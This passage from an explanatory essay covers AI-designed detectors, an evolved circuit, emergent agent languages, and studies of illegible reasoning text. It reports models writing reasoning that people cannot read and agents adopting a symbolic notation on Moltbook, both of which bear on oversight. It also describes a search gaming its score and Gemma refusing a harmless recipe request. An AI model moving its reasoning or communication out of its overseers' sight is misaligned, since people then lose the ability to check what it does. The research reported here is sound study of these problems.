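As with the graphs, the researchers started with every component in place. They defined a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter at its centre and a mirror on all four sides, and put light sources at the edges. A mirror that transmits all the light has the same effect as no mirror, so changing the numbers that describe the components can also change the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical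 Design* estimates that the larger grid has about 10³⁰ configurations, whereas people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

The search program, Urania, calculated the performance of each design with Finesse, a standard simulator for such instruments. In essence, it tried to minimise

∫ log *S*(*f*) d*f* + penalties

where *S*(*f*) is the noise divided by the response to a gravitational wave at frequency *f*, and the penalties rule out light intense enough to disrupt the optics or the detector. Urania improved about a thousand designs at a time, favoured the better ones as starting points, and removed parts that had no effect. Its best designs did not improve steadily. The score would hardly change for a long time and then jump when the search found a new strategy. The whole search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

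The team compared the new designs with LIGO Voyager, a human design for a future detector. They first had a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The table shows the best improvement in each range.

| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Designs | Best gain over tuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager |
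|---|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The paper's text gives the total as 50, but these numbers add up to 59, the figure in its chart of the whole collection. The gains are maximums. Averaged over the frequency range, the best supernova design was 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best neutron-star design was 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive still reaches 4.1 times as far and covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it could lead to many more discoveries.

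The main comparison left out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, they found it was unacceptably high in designs with very short optical cavities (spaces where light bounces between mirrors). They repeated the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

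Adhikari gave Quanta Magazine a much smaller figure. He said LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if the AI's ideas had been available when it was being built. His figure is for a real observatory and the table is for simulations of a future one, so they do not conflict. His is probably the better guide to how much one such idea would help in practice.

### What the physicists could explain

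Adhikari called the first designs a mess, without symmetry or beauty. People could study the simplified versions, but he would still have rejected one of them as ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team needed months to work out what that design did.

The paper explains three designs in detail. All three, and most of the others the team examined, send laser light into the arms from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner, so weaker lasers are enough. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager has one 152-watt laser. The physicists showed that this unusual arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, and they found a related design in an old proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders.

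The general-purpose design adds a three-kilometre cavity that filters the light before measurement. At low frequencies, much of the quantum noise comes from light pushing on the mirrors. The right filter lets physicists measure a combination of the light's properties in which this disturbance largely cancels. Theorists had already worked out the principle, and Quanta Magazine traces the ideas behind it to Russian physicists decades ago, but nobody had pursued them experimentally. The program's addition, sending a little of the filtered light back into the instrument, improves the sensitivity at 30 hertz by a factor of 1.4.

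In the supernova design, light passes between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, so its pressure moves them easily. To test the effect of this movement, Krenn and colleagues also simulated the design with all the mirrors infinitely heavy, so that light could not move them. By comparing the two versions, they found that light pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little quantum noise. They regard this as a new generalisation of a known effect, the optical spring.

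The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. The team gave up half of the design's sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain.

The other designs went into a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, for physicists to study. Hanks, who covered the work for The Debrief, describes many of the tricks in them as still baffling. In 2023, Krenn and his co-authors wrote that they could conceptualise several designs. Krenn was more pessimistic in 2026, when he and Champion wrote that half a year of analysis had not revealed the big picture. Both statements can be true, because the team can identify the parts of a few designs and explain what each does, but has no general principle for creating another good design without a search.

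Nobody has announced building any of these detectors. The researchers, whose study appeared in *Physical Review X* in April 2025, think most of the designs would not need extreme changes to LIGO's existing sites. A few could become upgrades if tests succeed, according to the Space.com article *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*.

### The 2026 *Nature* review

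In September 2026 *Nature* published *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, a review by Klimesch and colleagues. The review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors, according to Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*. In several of the reviewed studies, the computer's design matched or beat specialists' designs. Laboratories have built some of the computer designs.

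Philipp Haslinger, who heads the electron microscopy centre at TU Wien, expects the method to be useful where people have little intuition. He says microscopists are only starting to work systematically with entanglement, so a program may find designs that nobody would have thought of.

The review and Krenn both still leave the goal to people. Krenn considers it a hard part of the work to say exactly what one wants and to state every limit, such as the cost or the energy a device can absorb without exploding. His team found that a slightly wrong goal can lead to useless designs. Urania checks each design at 100 frequencies, and when the researchers used fewer, it produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and nowhere else.

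The method also needs a fast, accurate simulator. Simulation took most of Urania's 1.5 million hours, and *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces much of it with a neural network that imitates the simulator. This saves time, but a search could then also exploit the network's errors, so a final check with the ordinary simulator seems essential.

### Why an unexplained design can still be trusted

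These designs are among the easiest to trust of the machine-made results that people find hard to follow. Krenn and Champion point out that physicists can check them with tools independent of the algorithm that found them, because the designs rely only on established physics. The orbit predictor that had not learned gravity was harder to judge, because its success on familiar orbits did not show how it would do on a new problem.

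A detector can be calculated correctly and still be impossible to build, so Krenn and colleagues added small random errors, from one part in 100,000 to one part in 1,000, to all the parts of their three simplified designs. They then readjusted the settings an operator could change. The detectors lost some sensitivity, but the team did not consider the loss unreasonable. Control systems and imperfectly aligned beams need more study. A prototype would test all of this at once, as the Nanjing experiment did for entanglement swapping.

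If a design passes these tests, physicists lack only an explanation of why it works. They may not need one to use the device, but without it they cannot easily apply the idea to another instrument, and they will find it harder to track down a fault.

Logan Wright, the Yale physicist whose group lets Claude run its rubidium experiment, predicts that an AI system will soon design an experiment that people cannot comprehend, The News International reports. The newspaper adds that whether results nobody can comprehend would count as science is still open to discussion.

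The prediction could mean that people will not understand why an apparatus is so sensitive. In that sense it has arguably come true already, with the gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists could still calibrate such an instrument by moving a mirror a known distance and checking the reading, so they would know what it measured. The prediction could also mean that people will not understand what question an experiment is meant to answer, which would be far more serious. Neither calibration nor a simulator would help then, because both require someone to say what the result should be compared with. Krenn's designs have not yet raised this problem, because a person chose the question in all of his work.

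## An evolved circuit that used physics its designer had left out

Krenn's programs score each design in a simulator, so a design can use only the effects that the simulator includes. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex avoided that limit in an experiment he presented in 1996, because his program loaded every candidate circuit onto a real chip and scored the output. The best circuit did its job almost perfectly, but it relied on properties of the silicon that engineers normally leave out when they describe such chips.

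### Two tones and no clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, of which Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours, pass signals straight through, or do both. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

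The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting ticks until the input repeats. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long.

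The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection much as the formula-finding programs do. It started with 50 random strings. In each generation, the program loaded every string onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound in random order, five of each tone. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst *t* to give a reading *i*ₜ. The fitness measure was

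fitness ∝ | *k*₁ Σ *i*ₜ − *k*₂ Σ *i*ₜ |

with the first sum over the 1-kilohertz bursts and the second over the 10-kilohertz bursts. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round. The program kept the best string, bred 49 more from the higher-scoring ones, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.

The search depended on the details of the score. Thompson set the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. With equal constants, such wires scored slightly more than zero and the search never found anything better. Earlier attempts also failed, because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 and so gave no credit for small improvements.

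| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 volts for any input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz, roughly a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Clean for both tones |

Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 without seeing further change. At five seconds per circuit, it took two to three weeks.

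### The grey cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then froze the cells at a constant value, one at a time, and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left only 32 cells unfrozen.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay. But freezing the logic of another, at the bottom right, badly disrupted the circuit, even though the result of that logic was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

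The usual description of a digital chip leaves out such effects and treats a logic gate as something that takes in zeros and ones and puts out a zero or a one. A real gate is a small group of transistors whose voltage changes continuously. Designers can ignore this because they follow rules, usually enforced by a clock, that give each gate time to settle before another gate uses its output. Thompson's circuit had many feedback loops and no clock, so its gates did not have to settle. Voltages between 0 and 5 volts, tiny delays and stray interactions could all affect the result.

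### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. At 31°C the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kilohertz and 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kilohertz, so it separated the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz tones with a wide margin. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output began to drop briefly during the 10-kilohertz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to rise briefly during the 1-kilohertz tone. Temperature affected the output because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which depends on temperature.

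He also loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. The circuit was therefore partly tuned to the patch of silicon where it evolved, but the search could retune it quickly.

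### What later analysis explained

Later analysis divided the working cells into three parts. When the input goes high, the first two parts settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds, and the third holds the output steady. The circuit then seems completely inactive while the input stays high, which lasts 50 microseconds with the faster tone and 500 microseconds with the slower one. Yet it somehow measures this time, and sets its output accordingly within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low.

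The researchers found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. Probes in every feedback loop found no activity, and a detector built to catch very short stray signals caught none. They also simulated the circuit and built a copy from separate small chips, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

They did work out most of the later steps. After a pulse, the first part of the circuit oscillates in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts convert the start of that oscillation into a steady output. The grey cells lie on or beside the paths between the parts, where small changes in delay matter. Changing those delays in the simulation caused similar faults, so the delays explain the grey cells' influence fairly well.

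The researchers could not find what stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was an unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip that slowly charges or discharges. They ruled out signals circulating unseen and slow heating of the chip by its own current. Xilinx, the manufacturer, later discontinued this family of chips, which makes it harder to find the answer.

Even a partial explanation was useful because it showed that every pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so faults are unlikely to build up over months of use. No test during the search had lasted long enough to check for such a buildup.

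### Beyond the design model

Thompson's circuit did something that the design model could not account for, but there is no good evidence that it did anything that the known laws of electromagnetism and semiconductors rule out. The failed simulation shows only that the simulation left something out. Every chip has stray capacitance, and the shift with temperature is what Thompson expected from ordinary resistance, capacitance and delay.

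However, nobody has derived the circuit's behaviour from those laws. That would require coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts interact, and building upwards from there. These restrictions make digital electronics intelligible by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because an engineer can tell what a gate will do without calculating any voltages. But they also prevent designers from using much of what the silicon can do. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would need, though he acknowledged that a genius might prove him wrong.

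A search on real hardware could, in principle, also use an effect unknown to physicists. At first it would look the same as a stray capacitance, because both would appear as an unexplained dependence on the material. Researchers would have to rule out the ordinary causes before claiming a new effect, and they never finished doing this for Thompson's circuit.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

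Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs radio chips that also look wrong to engineers, but for a different reason. Radio chips contain metal structures that guide, filter and combine signals. Engineers normally build these structures from a small set of standard shapes. Sengupta's group instead divides the area into a grid and uses a program to select which tiles to fill with metal. An 18-by-18 grid allows about 10⁹⁷ layouts.

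*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), from another group, shows how such a search can work. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a layout's electrical response in under a millisecond, using 600,000 examples expanded from about 75,000 circuits. A genetic algorithm then used these predictions to look for a layout that met the specification.

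The Princeton group's best-documented result is an amplifier described in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023). It works across an unusually wide band, from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Depending on the frequency, its maximum output is about 47 to 89 milliwatts and its efficiency is 16 to 24.7%. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises a 2026 article by Sengupta, the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

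Sengupta's later work suggests that he put it too strongly when he said of AI-designed chips, in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write that how pixelated passives work "has received little study" and that engineers have no established method for repairing one that fails. They gave layouts to Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to translate each into a circuit of familiar components such as inductors and capacitors.

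The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but its frequency estimates were less accurate. On the layouts designed by a genetic algorithm, it typically placed features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it identified the intended operating frequency in only three of eight cases. The translations were still good enough to use. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that had missed their specifications, and allowed it to change up to 12 tiles and run five simulations for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

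In one of these designs, the model identified a large patch of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to connect the plate to the signal path instead. The original design lost about 17% of the available power. The model predicted that the change would cut the loss to 9%, and the simulation gave 10%. Accurately predicting the effect of a small change is good evidence that the underlying explanation is at least partly right. The repair rate is harder to judge, because the researchers did not test whether random or automatic changes would have done as well with the same number of simulations.

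These layouts use non-standard shapes, but engineers can still simulate them with existing electromagnetic theory. Thompson's circuit did not work in simulation. The Princeton layouts come from a search based on simulation, so they cannot depend on the peculiarities of one piece of silicon. They can still fail if the neural network predicts badly or the factory makes the shapes imprecisely.

### Catching a design that depends on one device

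Thompson's experiments suggest several tests. Engineers can load a design onto other chips, preferably from different production batches, and vary the temperature and supply voltage. They can hold constant the parts that should make no difference. They can also simulate the design or rebuild it from other components. If the copy fails, the original probably depends on something missing from the model. A design that fails this last test may still be useful, but engineers have to measure its limits because they cannot calculate them.

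It is better to include such variation in the search itself. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit tuned to one chip would score badly. He had some reason to expect this to work, because his first circuit worked perfectly across the whole range of temperatures it was exposed to during the search.

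Designers who work in simulation can set similar conditions. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes a 2026 study in which researchers used an algorithm to design parts for light-based chips, some up to 500 times smaller than usual. They first limited the algorithm to designs a factory could make, including by restricting how sharply the structures could curve, and then built the parts successfully.

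Testing ten chips would catch a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If a circuit fails on a quarter of all chips, the chance that it works on all ten randomly chosen chips is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If it fails on one chip in twenty, the chance that it works on all ten is about 60%. The final test also needs chips that were not used in the search, because a search that uses the same ten chips throughout can produce a circuit tuned to those ten.

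An explanation of how a circuit works helps engineers decide what to test. If they know that it relies on a stray capacitance to keep time, they can look up how that capacitance varies with temperature, age and manufacturing. Without an explanation, they have to guess which conditions matter, and the circuit could pass all their tests and still fail under a condition they didn't think to vary.

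## Languages and codes that machines make for one another

Thompson's search scored each circuit only on its output, so the circuit could use any property of the silicon that helped. Similarly, when researchers train two programs to talk to each other and score only the result of the conversation, the programs can come to use words in any way that helps. The best-known example is a 2017 negotiation experiment at Facebook, which many newspapers reported as machines inventing their own language.

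### Facebook's negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained AI agents to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and the researchers chose the values so that the agents could not both score 10. The agents exchanged messages in English until one marked the deal as done. Each then separately stated who would get what, and both scored zero if their statements differed.

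The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a copy of itself using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of an agent writing "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it wanted three items and the other could have the rest. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to the shorthand that groups of people develop. Gizmodo quotes his example that saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an item.

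The team froze one of the two agents, so that the other had to stay comprehensible to a partner trained on human English. They also added one round of imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The agents then kept to English and still bargained harder. The best version, which also planned ahead, averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2. Against people it averaged only 4.6 points to their 4.2, because 43% of those negotiations ended without a deal. It tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

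Facebook published this work in mid-June 2017. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) recounts that a month later a technology site asked whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages. By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut the agents down. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including an Australian television channel's report of an "artificial intelligence emergency". But the June paper had already described freezing one agent, which was an ordinary training choice. Mike Lewis, the lead author, said the team had wanted bots that could talk to people.

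### Why the words drifted

Suppose the speaking agent uses a rule *S* to turn a meaning *m* into a message, and the listening agent uses a rule *L* to turn the message into a decision. The reward depends only on the decision, *L*(*S*(*m*)). Now let *π* be any reshuffling of the possible messages, and change both rules to match:

*S*′(*m*) = *π*(*S*(*m*)) and *L*′(*x*) = *L*(*π*⁻¹(*x*))

The two changes cancel, so *L*′(*S*′(*m*)) = *L*(*S*(*m*)). Every deal has the same outcome as before, so the reward is the same for English and for English with all its words swapped for one another. The Columbia program had the same freedom to choose unfamiliar variables when it described a pendulum.

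Training consists of many small adjustments. If both agents adjust together, nothing keeps a word close to its human use. Freezing the listener keeps *L* constant, so a speaker that starts using words differently will lose points.

### Codes that start from nothing

Other researchers study agents that begin with no language. In a typical experiment, one network receives a description of an object and sends a string of arbitrary symbols, and a second network has to identify the object from the string. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) tested whether the resulting codes were compositional, meaning that they combined parts with separate meanings, as "red square" does. It also tested whether agents could communicate about combinations of properties they had not seen in training.

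The standard measure of compositionality is topographic similarity. It is the correlation, over all pairs of objects, between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. Here are two possible codes for four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | bb |
| Blue circle | ba | ba |
| Blue square | bb | ab |

In code A the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Two messages differ in as many letters as their objects differ in properties, so the correlation is 1. Code B also follows a rule, but its correlation is −0.5. Its second letter gives the shape and its first gives the colour, but the letters for red and blue swap when the object is a square. A person could work this out for four messages, but probably not for a code that combined dozens of properties in this way.

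In the study, agents could communicate perfectly about new combinations using codes that were not compositional in any intuitive sense. Scores for compositionality did not correlate with success on new combinations. A code in which each position had a fixed role, like code A, was enough for success but not necessary. So an agent's success on new combinations is not evidence that people could read its code.

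However, new agents learned the more compositional codes more easily, even when their design differed from that of the agents that developed the code. Human languages must also be learnable by newcomers with limited memories, whereas an agent that can memorise a separate name for every object has little need to describe objects by combining words. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) proposes that neural agents' codes differ from human language partly because the agents lack these memory limits, and partly because they do not take turns as speaker and listener.

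### Agents' notation on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents that went online in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million registered agents. Some of them stopped using English, according to Asimov Press.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent called SendItHighor complained in a post that English was wordy, ambiguous and inefficient for machines to process. The agent proposed a notation of 256 logical symbols, including Δ for transformation, ⊕ for creation and ⇒ for implication. Other agents replied in the notation, suggested improvements and extended it to control household devices and other connected equipment.

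Wang and colleagues call this "language encryption" and see it as part of a general drift away from language that people can read. One thread is weak evidence for that. They did not test whether the agents could use the notation to say anything that a person with the list of symbols could not follow, and people already use Δ for change and ⇒ for implication. Replacing a common English word with a rare symbol may save nothing, because the word is often a single token already.

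The cause probably differed from Facebook's too. Kahn points out that the agents on Moltbook run on finished models, whose weights no longer change, so rewards cannot gradually alter how they use words. The models were also trained on a great deal of science fiction, and probably on the news coverage from 2017. A convention can still spread on Moltbook because agents read one another's posts, but a person can learn it from the same posts.

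It is also unclear how much of the material comes from agents acting on their own, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that this is disputed. Kahn reports that one researcher looked into the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

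### Programming languages for models

People have also proposed notations designed for AI. Python and similar languages serve the computers that run programs and the people who read them. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) treats language models as a third audience and proposes an "AI-oriented grammar" that expresses the same programs in fewer tokens. A model handles code one token at a time, so shorter code takes less time and energy to process.

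Code like this might be unpleasant to read, but it would not be hard to translate. A computer can run a program only if every symbol has an exact meaning, so software can also convert the program back into an ordinary layout. The same is true of proofs that models write in Lean. But the conversion cannot supply an explanation that nobody wrote, such as a comment about what a step is for. A new language would also start without the enormous amount of human-written code from which models learn to program.

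### Reasoning text that departs from English

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train this reasoning largely by rewarding correct answers, which leaves the wording as free as it was in the Facebook experiment. OpenAI's model o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Caleb Biddulph attributes this to drift, because nothing rewarded o3 for writing like a person. He doubts that it is an efficient private language, since an efficient language would be unlikely to repeat a word several times in a row.

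It is hard to measure how common such text is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models on hard science questions and had another model grade the legibility of their reasoning. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes produced text that was hard or impossible to read. DeepSeek's R1 was among the worst, with an average illegibility score of 4.3.

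Much of R1's gibberish turned out to come from badly configured servers, which can scramble a model's output. R1 is an open model that many companies run on their own servers. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with a different company's servers. The average score fell to 2.3, and no text was worse than moderately hard to read. R1 also answered wrongly less often, 29% of the time instead of 40%. Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

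Jose's results for another model, QwQ, may be less affected. When he cut off its reasoning where it became illegible and demanded an immediate answer, wrong answers rose by 36%. This suggests the model was using the illegible text, but readers objected that the cut could also have removed sensible steps that came later. Jose also collected 100 answers to each question and found almost no correlation between legibility and correctness, so if QwQ did use the illegible text, it did no better with it than with plain language.

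Part of the difficulty is grading how legible the reasoning is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, from April 2026, describes trouble reproducing the effect in open models and the limits of using AI judges to detect it. Different judges gave inconsistent scores and might mark text down just because it contained Chinese.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the beginning of a larger model's reasoning and tested whether the small models could finish the problem, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the small models' accuracy. A high average means that a weaker reader can easily use the reasoning. Their 84,396 samples came from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and logic questions.

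More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so strong reasoning does not have to be hard to follow. A model may also rank low because it leaves out steps, as an expert does when writing for another expert, and not because its language is strange. The test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it may miss what happens on the hardest problems, where Jose found the least legible text.

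Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders depend on the companies for information about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were concerned that the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes its written reasoning less legible. Researchers can also try to translate a model's internal activity into text, a method that does not depend on the model's written reasoning.

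There is good evidence that reasoning text can drift away from ordinary English, but little evidence so far that the drift makes models more capable. Further training could change that. A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that models may first produce gibberish by accident and later learn to use it, which would also explain why experiments disagree.

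### What a machine language could say

These codes raise the more general question of whether a machine language could express something that no human language can. For exact descriptions, the question has had a mathematical answer since the 1960s.

Call a language universal if people can use it to write any program that a computer could run. The description length of *x* in a language *U*, written *K*ᵤ(*x*), is the length of the shortest text in *U* that specifies *x* completely. Here *x* can be anything that a finite string of symbols can record, such as a number, a proof or the blueprint of a detector. The invariance theorem covers any two universal languages *U* and *V*:

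*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*

The constant *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*.

The proof uses a translator written in *U*, a text that explains how to carry out any instructions in *V*. Someone can write one because *U* is universal. Putting the translator in front of the shortest description of *x* in *V* gives a text in *U* that specifies *x*. This text is as long as the description and the translator combined, so the constant *c* is the length of the translator.

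English with mathematical notation is universal in this sense, since people can use it to write out the rules of any programming language. English can therefore specify any such object that a machine language can.

The constant can be very large, though. Suppose the translator is a million characters long. A machine text of 1,000 characters then has an English version of at most 1,001,000 characters, nearly all of it the translator. A thousand such texts would need only about two million characters in total, because the reader needs the translator only once. Like a course in a foreign language, the translator is more worthwhile for someone who has a lot to read.

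The translator for a concept that a neural network has learned might have to contain much of the network. Even talkie, which is small by current standards, has 13 billion weights. Reading them at one per second without stopping would take about 410 years.

The theorem is also only about length. An English text built this way starts with a manual and then repeats the machine text unchanged. A reader could follow the manual step by step and arrive at *x* without understanding it.

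### Abbreviations inside abbreviations

A machine text can also be short because its words stand for longer sequences of words. For example, a language might define two new terms at each level. Each first-level term stands for a phrase of ten ordinary words, and each higher-level term stands for a sequence of ten terms from the level below. A single term at level *n* then stands for 10ⁿ ordinary words, while each level adds only 20 words of definitions.

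| Level of the term | Words in all the definitions | Ordinary words in the full expansion | Reading time at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 60 | 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 120 | 1,000,000 | 67 hours |
| 9 | 180 | 1,000,000,000 | 7.6 years without a break |

A message of one ninth-level term would be far too long to read if it were translated using only words that people already know. An English speaker could avoid this by adopting the new terms and copying out the 180 words of definitions, which takes a few minutes.

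With the definitions, the text is short but the concepts are unfamiliar. Each term makes sense only to someone who understands the level below it. Mathematics students face the same problem and spend years on the lower levels before they can understand a one-line theorem about the upper ones.

A machine's exact description can in principle be translated into English, but the translation may be too long to read, or short but full of concepts that nobody has learned yet. People cannot always tell whether a shorter translation exists, because no program can find the shortest description of every text.

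### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people should coin words for machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where the two seem to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a part of a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, to remind people that the machine's concept of sentiment probably differs from theirs.

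Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts because long descriptions in existing words are too clumsy to think with. Someone who had to describe a house afresh every time would also struggle to form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". They largely accept that existing words would be enough if people gave longer descriptions, and the invariance theorem supports this for exact descriptions. They also expect machine concepts to diverge from human ones once models surpass people, because the models will then rely on ideas that people do not have. This is their response to the objection that machine concepts will come to match human ones as models improve.

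They tried the idea on Gemma, an open model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary and trained only its numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

Two of the three experiments taught Gemma a new word for a human concept. In one, the word meant keeping to a requested length. Gemma had never met the length limits when asked in plain English, but it often did with the new word. In the other, the word meant variety. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would have had a 69% chance after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became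 much more varied.

Only the third experiment used a word to convey a concept from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean the kind of answer it scored highly. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for ones that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not" this word. The word worked with "not" even though the training had never combined the two.

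This let people refer to Gemma's standard without defining it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they expect new words to help most with ideas just beyond what people already know. They had to read Gemma's answers to find out what this word meant. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to give a recipe when asked for the opposite, citing the danger of cooking with hazardous ingredients.

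## The Navier–Stokes proof: checked by computer, hard to read

A program can check a proof written in Lean even if nobody understands it, so mathematicians can accept a result before they learn anything from it. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a 166-page paper and a proof in Lean. The Lean proof passed the check, but mathematicians found the paper very hard to learn from. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean code do not contain the same proof.

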